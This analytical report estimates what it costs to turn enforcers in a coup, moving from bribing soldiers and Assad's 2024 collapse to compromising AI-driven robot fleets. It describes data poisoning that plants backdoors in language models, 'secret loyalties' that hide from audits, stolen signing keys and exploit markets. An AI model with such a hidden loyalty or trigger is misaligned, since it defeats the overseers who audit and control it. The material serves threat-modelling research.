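Most soldiers would cost more to bribe than the neighbours, who care only about whether the land is sold. A commander also risks prison for his own part in a coup, whether or not that part was decisive. Dal Bó analyses bribery when members of a group face a personal risk of this kind. Suppose a plotter needs two commanders out of three, and each would lose $400,000 if the government fell and values the personal risk of joining at $200,000. The plotter can pay all three $200,000 and promise another $400,000 to anyone whose choice proves decisive. If all three join, no one's choice is decisive, so he pays $600,000,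 half the cost of buying two commanders outright. But if each commander would lose $100,000 from the government's fall and values the personal risk at $400,000, this scheme costs $1.2 million, while buying two outright costs $1 million. An officer considering treason seems closer to the second case.

A plotter would also struggle to say whose choice was decisive, because a coup, unlike a committee, has no voting rule or vote counter, and nobody knows exactly how many garrisons it requires. Dal Bó finds that if the developer can reward only a neighbour's own vote, or only the overall result, she has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, which would cost her $100,000.

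The plotter also might not pay. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps her promises, which is reasonable for a corporation that lobbies one legislature after another and needs a reputation. A plotter usually makes his offer once, so he has less need of one. He could also owe an enormous sum, because if exactly as many commanders turn as the coup needs, each of them was decisive and he owes them all. If he bribes 60 commanders, needs 30, and each turns half the time, this would happen in about one attempt in ten.

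One of Dal Bó's conditions, that the people offered bribes cannot bind each other to refuse, does suit an army. The neighbours could bind themselves with a contract that fines anyone who votes yes, and political parties can do something similar for legislators through party discipline. Officers who have each received a secret offer can hardly draw up such a contract.

I think the part that applies best to enforcers doesn't require a clever offer. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who tried to bribe jurors.

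From the testimony, he appears to have wanted each juror to believe he had already bought the rest. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains why this would work: people who think their own vote is unlikely to matter will sell it for less. A soldier who thinks the government will fall whatever he does is in a similar position and may not ask for money at all.

### The Syrian army in late 2024

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive towards Aleppo, Syria's second city. They entered it two days later, took Hama on 5 December and reached Damascus on 8 December, by which time President Bashar al-Assad had fled. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 attackers faced at least 60,000 troops.

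Much of Assad's army left without fighting. In Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript at an outpost near Idlib, says his commanding officer telephoned from another post behind the front to warn that a rebel convoy was coming and tell the unit to stand and fight. Khouli put his phone in airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked away. "I looked back and saw everyone walking behind me," he said. He had deserted once before, and a patrol had caught him and sent him to prison for 52 days, but few others were leaving then, and patrols can't round up an army that deserts together.

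Rumours spread the collapse of Assad's army faster than the rebels could. A senior officer told New Lines Magazine that four rebels in Syrian army gear walked up to a guard post on a strategic hill, asked for water and killed the men there. The loss of the hill set off rumours of a full-scale offensive just as rebel drones appeared in large numbers, and troops abandoned more than 40 miles of front. In EMEA Tribune's *The implosion of Assad's army*, a lieutenant in the supposedly elite Fourth Division, stationed near Damascus, describes panic among officers and men who saw how quickly Aleppo's defenders had given up. *How Syria's rebels overcame years of a bloody stalemate to topple Assad* (Fahim, Morris and colleagues, 2024) quotes a soldier outside Homs who did not want to fight after towns had been falling one after another for more than a week.

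Many people in Aleppo had seen so little fighting that they said the army's leaders had "sold" the city. New Lines Magazine treats this as a rumour, and none of these accounts names a commander who took the rebels' money. Some of the commanders' behaviour looked suspicious. More than 6,000 troops gathered at an air base east of Aleppo to form a new defensive line, but they scattered when their general could not be found. Near Hama, some commanders received orders to withdraw while another had orders to hold, and army units briefly fought each other over the conflicting orders.

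Bribed generals could have caused such scenes, but so could the rivalry between senior officers that New Lines Magazine describes, or a breakdown in communications. The government blamed hacked communications for the loss of Aleppo, according to Al Majalla's *Revealed*. New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad’s Army* reports that a malicious phone app had been circulating among officers since early summer. The evidence that the rebels paid commanders is weak, though secret payments might still come to light.

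There is much better evidence of bribery inside the army. Khouli said that comrades with money paid officers $100 to get out of service. Other officers sent soldiers home and kept their salaries. Khouli's outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, and an Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of 30 with only eight present. Middle East Eye's *The Syrian army's collapse as told by the soldiers who fled* recounts that on 5 December a lieutenant bribed his commander for leave, and ten minutes later the commander rang to say he had changed his mind. In effect, soldiers were paying to stand aside, which helped the rebels at no cost to them.

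Pay was very low, though the figures vary. Khouli earned about $40 a month, New Lines Magazine says the soldiers' last salary was barely over $20, and the soldier outside Homs said he received about $2. Low pay helps explain why so few wanted to fight, but not why they stopped in those particular twelve days, since the army had held largely frozen front lines since 2020 on poor pay. A promise to raise salaries by 50 percent as the rebels closed in made little difference, perhaps because a government about to fall cannot keep such promises.

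Morale had also been worsening for years. Soldiers complained of stolen rations and of officers who sold the army's fuel and generators. Then in 2024 the army lost its allies. Iranian advisers and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had supplied much of its command structure and many of its best fighters. Many of the advisers left that spring after Israeli air strikes, and most of Hezbollah's fighters had gone by October. Syrian soldiers who had counted on them to win now had less reason to expect victory.

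Fear gave soldiers reasons both to fight and to flee. The Air Force's intelligence service threatened to punish "without leniency" any man who did not fight, yet desertions increased. Soldiers also feared the drones, although they disagreed about how dangerous these were. One officer said "the drones burned us down", while a lieutenant said his men had shot them down with rifles. Some units fought hard near Hama and lost, so the rebels did win part of the war by force.

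The most likely explanation is that corruption, low pay and poor morale had lowered soldiers' thresholds for years, and that the rest of the army concluded the government was finished after its allies did not help defend Aleppo and the city fell. Fear of drones and encirclement probably sped this up. One soldier in a brigade overlooking the presidential palace slept through the army's final collapse. He woke at 6 a.m. to find his officers gone and an armed rebel in his room. The rebel drove him to Homs, gave him food and money, and told him to go home.

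### More than two hundred coups

Armies turn together fairly often. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. This figure probably comes from the dataset in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which lists 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne count only overt, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader, and an attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The fall of Assad would not count as a coup, because the rebels came from outside the state.

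Later versions of the same dataset show that coups have continued at a slower rate. *Coups and regimes* lists 491 attempts and 245 successes since 1950, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* shows that the 245 successes run through 2024. That is about one successful coup per 50 country-years (one country observed for one year), over a total of more than 12,000. The risk varies widely between countries, with eight of 12 attempts succeeding in Syria and none of 13 in Venezuela. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

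The Cline Center's total is much higher, at 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts, in addition to the 281 conspiracies. Its data start five years earlier and include more kinds of plotter, such as rebels. Its researchers also added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded.

These datasets do not record how many soldiers took bribes, but the exposure calculation suggests that most can't have. Even if only one person in a hundred would report an approach, a plotter who approaches 70 people is slightly more likely than not to be reported, and armies have thousands or hundreds of thousands of members. Some soldiers who let a coup succeed were following a bribed commander, but many others must have stood aside because they expected everyone else to do so. The earlier example assumed that 10,000 human enforcers turn independently, so that 3,000 of them practically never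 turn at once. It therefore makes human forces look safer than they are.

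## What it costs to compromise a shared model, key or update

Soldiers may turn together because each expects the others to, whereas an attacker can turn machines together by taking control of the model they run, the key that signs their orders or the channel that updates them. The closest evidence on what an attempt costs (*F*) and how often it works (*s*) comes from experiments on language models, bribes to technicians, price lists for software flaws and experts' estimates of what attackers can do.

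### Poisoning a model

A model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In a patrol robot, it might judge whether a person is armed or turn an officer's spoken order into a route. An attacker who changes the model changes those judgements in every robot that runs it.

Outsiders can influence a model through its training data. Companies train large language models on text, much of it collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes documents meant to teach the model a hidden behaviour and hopes that the company collects them. If this works, the model usually acquires a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted.

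Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very expensive to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 100, the documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

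So within this range, a larger model is no harder to poison than a small one. It may even be easier, because its developer needs text from more places, and an attacker can plant documents in any of them.

The backdoor was crude and made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. The equivalent in a robot would be to stop working. They also trained a model to switch from English to German. In a later stage of training, they trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and that they would otherwise refuse. In those experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

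Complying with forbidden requests is the closest of these to obeying an attacker, but it would not make the model serve him reliably. The backdoor works only when triggered, so he would have to get the trigger to each robot at the right moment. Later training might also have removed the backdoor by then. Developers put a raw model through several more rounds of training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of those rounds. When they continued training on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. They also worked only with text, whereas a drone's vision system probably learns from images that the manufacturer or the army keeps private, which an outsider can't poison by publishing on the web.

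Filters increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker has to plant. If a filter catches a share *f* of them, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − *f*) for 250 to get through. A filter that catches 99 percent raises the number to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9 percent raises it to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, make a similar calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters and point out that even the larger number would be a tiny part of its training data. However, they assume that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

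Poisoning can also work outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then get around the model's safety rules. One person did this, so it presumably cost little money. But Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot control whether the documents pass the filters or have the intended effect. For this route *F* may be tiny, but *s* is probably tiny too if the aim is to make a machine change sides.

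### From a backdoor to a secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors from secret loyalties. A model with a basic backdoor responds to a trigger. They imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack whatever carries it. In this report's terms, the drone stands aside. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger. It would look for ways to advance the attacker's interests in situations the attacker had not foreseen, and would hide what it was doing.

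A plotter would much rather have robots that are secretly loyal to him than robots that respond only to a particular marking, because he can't anticipate everything that will happen during a coup. If the palace guard moved to another building, a loyal robot would follow the guard, while one that responds only to the marking would be useless.

The attacker might plant both in the same way, by poisoning the training data. The two differ mainly in what the model is able to do. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme for an attacker, but they think models may gain these abilities soon. AI systems have become much better at working without supervision during 2026, so the judgement about current models may not hold for long.

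Narrower versions already exist in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only question a model almost never found its loyalty unless they knew whom it served. They also report that a check of the training data did pick out poisoned examples.

Insiders have better ways to reach a model than outsiders do. Much of the data for the later rounds of training is private, and an employee who can add to it can also study the filters. An insider might even replace the finished model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. Developers can detect a replacement by computing a short fingerprint of the approved model file and checking that every machine runs a file with the same fingerprint. This does not help if the approved model was already poisoned.

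### Taking over a key or an update channel

An attacker who has the signing key can send the robots new software, including a new model, so he does not need to influence their training. Stealing the key is therefore a more dependable way to make them obey than poisoning.

The update channel consists of the people and computers that write, check, sign and deliver the software. If an attacker inserts his code before the signing step, he doesn't need to steal the key, because the manufacturer signs the code for him. If he controls only the delivery server, he can withhold updates but can't forge them.

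A careful manufacturer keeps its signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that only a handful of engineers can use to sign updates. Many more people can change the code that goes into an update, including outside suppliers and the volunteers who maintain the free software it includes.

Robots can't tell when an update was signed with a stolen key, but the manufacturer can if it keeps a record of everything it has signed and compares that record with what the robots have installed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend having several people approve each new model, having someone independent check it against the approved version, and logging who agreed to what. If an attacker changes the code before the manufacturer signs it, the comparison won't reveal the change, so the manufacturer has to find it by reading or testing the software.

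Even with the key, the attacker has to write software that works on the robots. This requires engineers who understand the machines, and preferably a robot to practise on. These costs belong in *F*, and no public source gives a figure for them.

### The price of a technician

Attackers can also use bribery to compromise a shared system, but they need to bribe only a few technicians instead of many soldiers. In 2025 thieves paid an employee of C&M Software, which connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment system. According to the police, the employee, João Nazareno Roque, received 5,000 reais for his login details and another 10,000 for further help, about $2,700 in all. The thieves then took at least 541 million reais, about $100 million, from a single client of the company.

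Police arrested Roque within days. An arrest that late would not have helped the owner of a robot fleet, because a plotter's technician has to stay undetected only until the plotter controls the machines.

The best-known offer to a technician in the United States was several hundred times larger. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $500,000, and later $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, Tesla informed the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov.

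These two cases show that prices vary enormously, but they aren't enough to estimate the exposure risk *q*, because companies and police tend to hear about approaches that someone reports or that end in an obvious theft. They may not hear about a technician who refuses and tells no one, or one who helps a foreign intelligence service and has every reason to hide it.

Both employees were also selling help with a theft. A technician who helps to turn a police force faces a much harsher punishment, and the formula for a commander's minimum bribe suggests how this affects the price. Suppose he has a 30 percent chance of being caught. He expects to lose $300,000 in pay, and he would pay $4 million to avoid the punishment, which adds $1.2 million. If his loyalty adds $200,000 and he has nothing to fear from a change of government, he will want at least $1.7 million. That is more than three times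 the $500,000 of the garrison commander in the earlier example. (These values are again invented.)

If the plotter needs two such technicians, he pays $3.4 million, compared with $30 million for 60 commanders. Secrecy improves by an even larger factor. At a *q* of 5 percent, two approaches stay secret 90 percent of the time, while 60 approaches stay secret less than 5 percent of the time.

However, the plotter now depends on both technicians. With 60 commanders, he could succeed even if many failed him, but two technicians who each deliver half the time will both deliver only one time in four. They can also hold out for more than the minimum they would accept, like the commander of the only unit that guards the palace. Requiring more signatures makes both problems worse for the plotter.

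In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 specialists how an attacker might steal an AI company's research secrets. The specialists gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired, as well as employees who give secrets away in casual conversation. The ranking may not carry over exactly to signing keys, which are harder to give away in conversation than research ideas.

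Sometimes the plotter already works at the company. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence any internal review. For the head of a robot manufacturer, *F* might be almost entirely the risk of being caught.

### Flaws for sale

Instead of approaching people, an attacker can buy a way into the computers. Brokers publish the prices they will pay for working code that exploits a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2024 its competitor Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for a comparable attack on an iPhone. The Russian firm Operation Zero had advertised up to $20 million in 2023 for attacks on either kind of phone.

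These are offers to sellers, so they are weak evidence of how many sales took place or what the final customers paid. They also cover some of the best-protected products in the world. A robot maker's office computers may be much easier to break into, and an attacker may not need a new flaw if the company has been slow to install updates. The robots' own software could be easier or harder to break into. Fewer researchers have looked for flaws in it, so more may remain, but someone has to get hold of a robot before looking.

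States can spread the cost of a flaw over many operations. RAND (2024), in its study of how attackers might steal AI models, gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who estimates that an attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. It argues that a state that already has such tools pays far less to use them again. *F* may therefore be much lower for an intelligence service than for a newcomer.

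Other attacks mainly take time. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small free program found in most versions of Linux, and added a backdoor to it in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and found the backdoor before it had reached most users. The attack failed because one person looked into a small delay, which is a reason to be careful with high estimates of *s*.

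### Budgets and chances by type of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* offers the best public scale for *F*. It divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It estimates each class's chance of carrying out each of 38 kinds of attack, based on the opinions of specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes in 2026. The three kinds of attack below seem closest to what a plotter would need.

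| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Bribes and cooperation | Obtaining secret material that a security system relies on | Tampering with code that the target uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months | $1 million | 60–80% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
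| Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 60–80% | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Top states' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Over 80% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

A signing key is one example of the secret material a security system relies on. By these estimates, bribing someone is easier than getting the key, and multiplying the budget by ten doesn't move the chance of either into a higher band.

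RAND drew up these classes for the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) and left out tampering, including data poisoning. Tampering may be easier to begin, since a plotter may only need to add a small file, whereas a thief has to take an enormous one without being stopped. But the thief has succeeded once the file is out, and the plotter still needs his change to work on the robots and stay hidden until he uses it.

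The percentages are also not values of *s*. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. It assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and it bases each score on the most capable attacker in the class. A well-run military supplier should be harder to break into.

However, many of the national security specialists told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public, so outsiders may underestimate what is possible. The specialists disagreed most about the strongest attackers. A capable state can also try repeatedly, and RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 $10 million operations a year. If each attempt on a fleet had an independent 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts would have about a 52 percent chance of producing at least one success.

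The budgets look low for a newcomer. A budget of $10 million for 100 specialists over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would hardly cover their salaries in a rich country, let alone a bribe of $1.7 million or an exploit at a broker's prices. The class makes more sense for a state that already owns the tools and infrastructure, as RAND assumes.

### Cheaper attacks and faster repairs

AI is reducing the skilled labour that an attack requires. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had captured the entire network in three of ten attempts.

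A real manufacturer would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Still, the institute estimated that the task would take a human expert well over ten hours, and more capable models have appeared since April. The greatest change may be for small groups, since Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let moderately skilled attackers, such as terrorist organisations, attempt attacks that only states could carry out before. In RAND's terms, an attacker with a $10,000 budget might gain some of the chances of success of one with $1 million.

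AI does less to reduce the other parts of *F*. It can help a plotter work out which technician has debts, but it doesn't change the punishment the technician fears or provide a robot to practise on.

The same tools help defenders, who can use them first. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic reported them to Mozilla, the browser's developer. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 having the model try to turn flaws into working attacks. It succeeded twice, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. At that point, finding a flaw was much easier than exploiting it, which favoured defenders.

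That advantage shrank within weeks. In a similar test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. But Mozilla also had early access, and fixed 271 flaws that the model found in a single release of Firefox.

Whether a robot manufacturer would benefit as much depends on how quickly it acts. It has the source code, which an outside attacker usually lacks, and it can search for flaws before it sells the first robot. But if it takes months to repair them, or if armies keep using robots with old software, attackers with the same AI tools can catch up. The repairs also arrive through the update channel, so a state that removes the channel to protect its robots from a false update leaves them with every flaw they were built with.

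### A range for *F* and *s*

RAND's estimates allow a rough calculation of *s* for an attacker who goes after a signing key. The estimated chance that he obtains secret material already accounts for earlier steps, such as bribing someone, so multiplying it by the chance of a successful bribe would count the bribe twice. The other factor in *s* is the chance that his software then works on the robots and stays hidden until he needs it. No one has measured that chance, and the values below are guesses.

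| Attempt | Budget (RAND's classes) | Chance of getting the key (middle of the experts' range) | Chance that the tampering works and stays hidden (guessed) | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small professional team | $1 million | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Large state-backed team | $10 million | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| A top state's highest priority | $1 billion | 50% | 60% | 30% |

For a fleet with a single signing key and ordinary commercial security, a reasonable range for *s* is therefore 3 to 30 percent. Good military security might bring the lower end down to 1 percent. A reasonable range for *F* is $1 million to $100 million. The upper figure is below RAND's largest budget because a state capable of such an operation already owns much of what it needs, but the size of that gap is a guess. *F* and *s* should rise together, so an attacker can't expect a 30 percent chance for $1 million unless the defender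 is careless or the attacker already has a senior job at the manufacturer.

Most of the measured figures fall outside this calculation, because none of them is the cost of making an armed robot change sides. Souly and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish, the Brazilian police established what one employee accepted, and the UK institute counted steps on a network with no defenders. The patrol robot example at the start assumed a cost of $2 million and a 10 percent chance of success. Both figures fall within their ranges, though a 10 percent chance is somewhat high for that price.

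## How much of a fleet one compromise turns

Even a successful compromise may turn only part of the fleet. In the patrol fleet example, that share, the reach *r*, was 0.8, but a realistic figure depends heavily on whether the attacker wants the robots to stop working or to obey him.

### Five conditions

A robot turns only if all of these hold:

- It contains the component that the attacker has compromised, in a version on which his attack works.
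- Its connection works when he needs it.
- It accepts the change. A robot with a low battery may not, and neither may one whose crew has postponed all updates.
- Nobody discovers the tampering and isolates the robot before he uses it.
- Once on the street, it behaves as he intended.

The probabilities below are invented. Each applies to the robots that have met the conditions above it, so multiplying them gives *r*.

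| Condition | Robots must stop working | Robots must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Same component and version | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Working connection | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Accepts the change | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Nobody isolates it first | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Behaves as intended | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **Reach (*r*)** | **0.80** | **0.31** |

An attacker who wants the robots to obey him needs the connection to last all day so he can send new orders. His software is also more complicated, so it can fail in more ways and crews have more to notice. In a fleet of 10,000, he turns about 3,100 robots, barely more than the seizure threshold of 3,000.

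The fourth condition covers only partial discovery, such as one station's crew noticing something odd and pulling the batteries out of its robots. If the manufacturer finds the tampering in time and withdraws the update everywhere, the attacker gets nothing. The success chance *s* already accounts for that risk.

A mistake by the attacker may also affect every robot at once, because they all run the same software. The 0.50 in the last column could mean that half of the robots obey him, or that there is an even chance that all of them do, in which case he gets about 6,300 robots or none.

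### How a few flaws might open most of an army

The patrol robots share an update channel because the police bought them all from one manufacturer. But an army buys drones, vehicles and ground robots from many companies, and a flaw in one product may not exist in the others. Forethought gives two reasons why an attacker might still take over enough of them at once. One is that a group whose AI is far better at hacking than anyone else's might find separate flaws in many systems at the same time.

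Shared design is the other way one compromise can turn much of a fleet. If one AI project pulls far ahead in military research, its AI systems may design most of an army's machines. If those systems work in a hurry, they may reuse the same techniques and software in nearly all the machines. A few flaws would then be enough to compromise most of the army's autonomous systems.

Turning a fleet by hacking requires an army that has widely deployed fully autonomous machines and an attacker who is much better at hacking than the defenders. For the machines to share flaws, one project must also dominate military design, and its AI systems must cut corners. But an attacker with an overwhelming lead could manage without shared flaws, and a smaller lead would be enough if nearly every machine had the same flaw.

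The assumption that one developer will dominate seems the least certain of these, but armies can end up with shared parts even if none does. Many drone makers build on the same free autopilot programs, and Ukrainian drones had problems at the same time in October because they relied on one satellite service. Reuse also helps the defender, because more people examine a widely used program and one repair fixes every machine that installs it.

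In Forethought's illustrative scenario, a president keeps the most advanced hacking tools for himself and a few senior officials. When the legislature opposes him, he disables some of the army's machines and uses the rest to impose martial law. He doesn't need every machine to obey. With the values in the table, 3,100 robots obey the attacker, and if the attacker can disable but not control another 4,900, only 2,000 remain under their owner's control.

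### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that hackers can rarely achieve so much at once. He compares them to spies who infiltrate an institution and use it against its owner. Both depend on staying hidden inside a system that someone else built, which forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation goes from start to effects. Intensity combines how badly it hurts each target with how many targets it hits. Control covers both the hacked system and the effects that follow.

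Other things being equal, a hacker who wants more speed, scale or precision has to accept less of the others. If he hurries, he has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. If he breaks into more computers, one of their owners is more likely to notice. If he wants precise effects, he has to prepare for longer or hit fewer targets. Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, took five years to develop. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the plant.

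Maschmeyer tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted its computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
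| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power for 75 minutes | A mistake made the commands meant to do more damage useless |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a scale that affected Ukraine's GDP | It spread out of control and caused collateral damage |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted a small number of targets | The hackers kept its spread under control |

Only NotPetya measurably changed the balance of power, and Maschmeyer argues that it grew so large because the hackers lost control of it. In the Kyiv attack, the hackers entered the wrong network addresses because they had missed that the equipment reversed addresses when it carried out commands. A plotter could prepare for more than two years and then lose a whole robot fleet to an equally small error.

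Five operations by one country's hackers are not much evidence for a general rule, and the result of the Kyiv attack may owe more to carelessness than to any trade-off. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who "screwed it up at some point". Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking tends to become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. A coup is important to the plotter but less urgent than a response to an invasion, because he can usually choose the date and take years to prepare.

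A fleet of identical robots should also loosen the trade-off, since what an attacker learns from one robot applies to all of them. But the risk of discovery still grows with the size of the fleet. If each of 10,000 robots independently has one chance in 10,000 of giving the tampering away, the tampering stays secret 37 percent of the time. At one chance in 1,000, it almost never does. In reality the chances aren't independent, because identical robots tend to either all show the same symptoms or all show none. An attacker can reduce the risk by sending out the change only hours before he needs it.

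Forethought and Maschmeyer disagree mostly about how capable the attacker will be. Maschmeyer expects hackers to escape the trade-off between speed, intensity and control only when they are both exceptionally skilled and lucky. Forethought assumes an attacker with more skill and labour than any hacker has had so far, who could improve all three together. AI could plausibly provide that skill and labour, but the defender's AI would also be looking for tampering, so the attacker would need a large lead over the defender as well as good tools.

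In a later paper, *Subverting Skynet* (2022), Maschmeyer applied the idea to autonomous weapons. He argues that their software inevitably contains flaws, which an enemy can exploit to degrade the weapons, disable them or turn them against their makers. The enemy can manipulate the algorithm while engineers are designing it, poison the training data, or alter physical objects that the weapons respond to. A change to the algorithm or the data can affect every weapon that runs the model, whereas a misleading pattern painted on a truck affects only weapons whose sensors detect it.

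*Subverting Skynet* found no technical fix available in 2022. It recommends counterintelligence and keeping enough human soldiers to overpower machines that go rogue, although both would make the weapons less useful. The paper shows that turning such weapons is possible in principle, which is consistent with the earlier finding that hackers seldom keep control of what they start. According to a review in Lawfare, Maschmeyer's later book concludes that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion. If that holds for armed robots, bribing people may remain the more reliable way to turn enforcers, even where machines are cheaper to reach.

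### Stopping machines and steering them

Attacks and accidents have hit large numbers of machines, though none of those listed below were military robots. The first row counts organisations, each of which may own thousands of computers.

| Case | Exposed | Affected | Control over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 33,000 customers | Fewer than 18,000 installed the backdoor; attackers exploited about 100 | Extensive, in the few networks they chose |
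| Viasat, 2022 | Home and business modems on one satellite network | Tens of thousands | None after the modems stopped |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | Windows computers with recent versions of its software, online during 78 minutes | About 8.5 million | None |
| Unitree, 2025 | Four robot models, within Bluetooth range | None known outside researchers' tests | Complete, in the tests |

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence slipped a backdoor into Orion's updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed as usual. Fewer than 18,000 of some 33,000 customers installed a tampered version, so the backdoor reached at most about 55 percent. The hackers then spied on roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, well under 1 percent of those that had installed it.

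The hackers mostly chose to keep that share small. Their backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, and they ignored most of the networks it had opened. This caution probably helped them stay hidden for about nine months. It fits Maschmeyer's trade-off, since they kept secrecy and control by using only a fraction of their reach. A plotter who needs thousands of robots on the same night can't be so selective.

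On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers seeking to disrupt Viasat's satellite service used the company's own management network to send modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline. Government users whose service Viasat managed directly kept their connections, even though they relied on the same satellite. In Germany, the attack cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity. Viasat did not publish how many modems were exposed, so nobody outside the company can calculate *r*.

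The largest case was an accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its Falcon software. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running macOS or Linux. An attacker with the same access could presumably have crashed just as many, but the accident provides no evidence that he could have made them do anything useful.

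In September 2025, two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published a flaw that gave them full control of four models of walking robot, two of them humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots all used the same secret key for setting up their wireless connection, so the same attack worked on all of them. An infected robot could also infect others within Bluetooth range. In principle, an attacker could spread the infection through a crowded depot and still miss every robot out on patrol. The researchers demonstrated control of individual robots but not of a fleet. Unitree said that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

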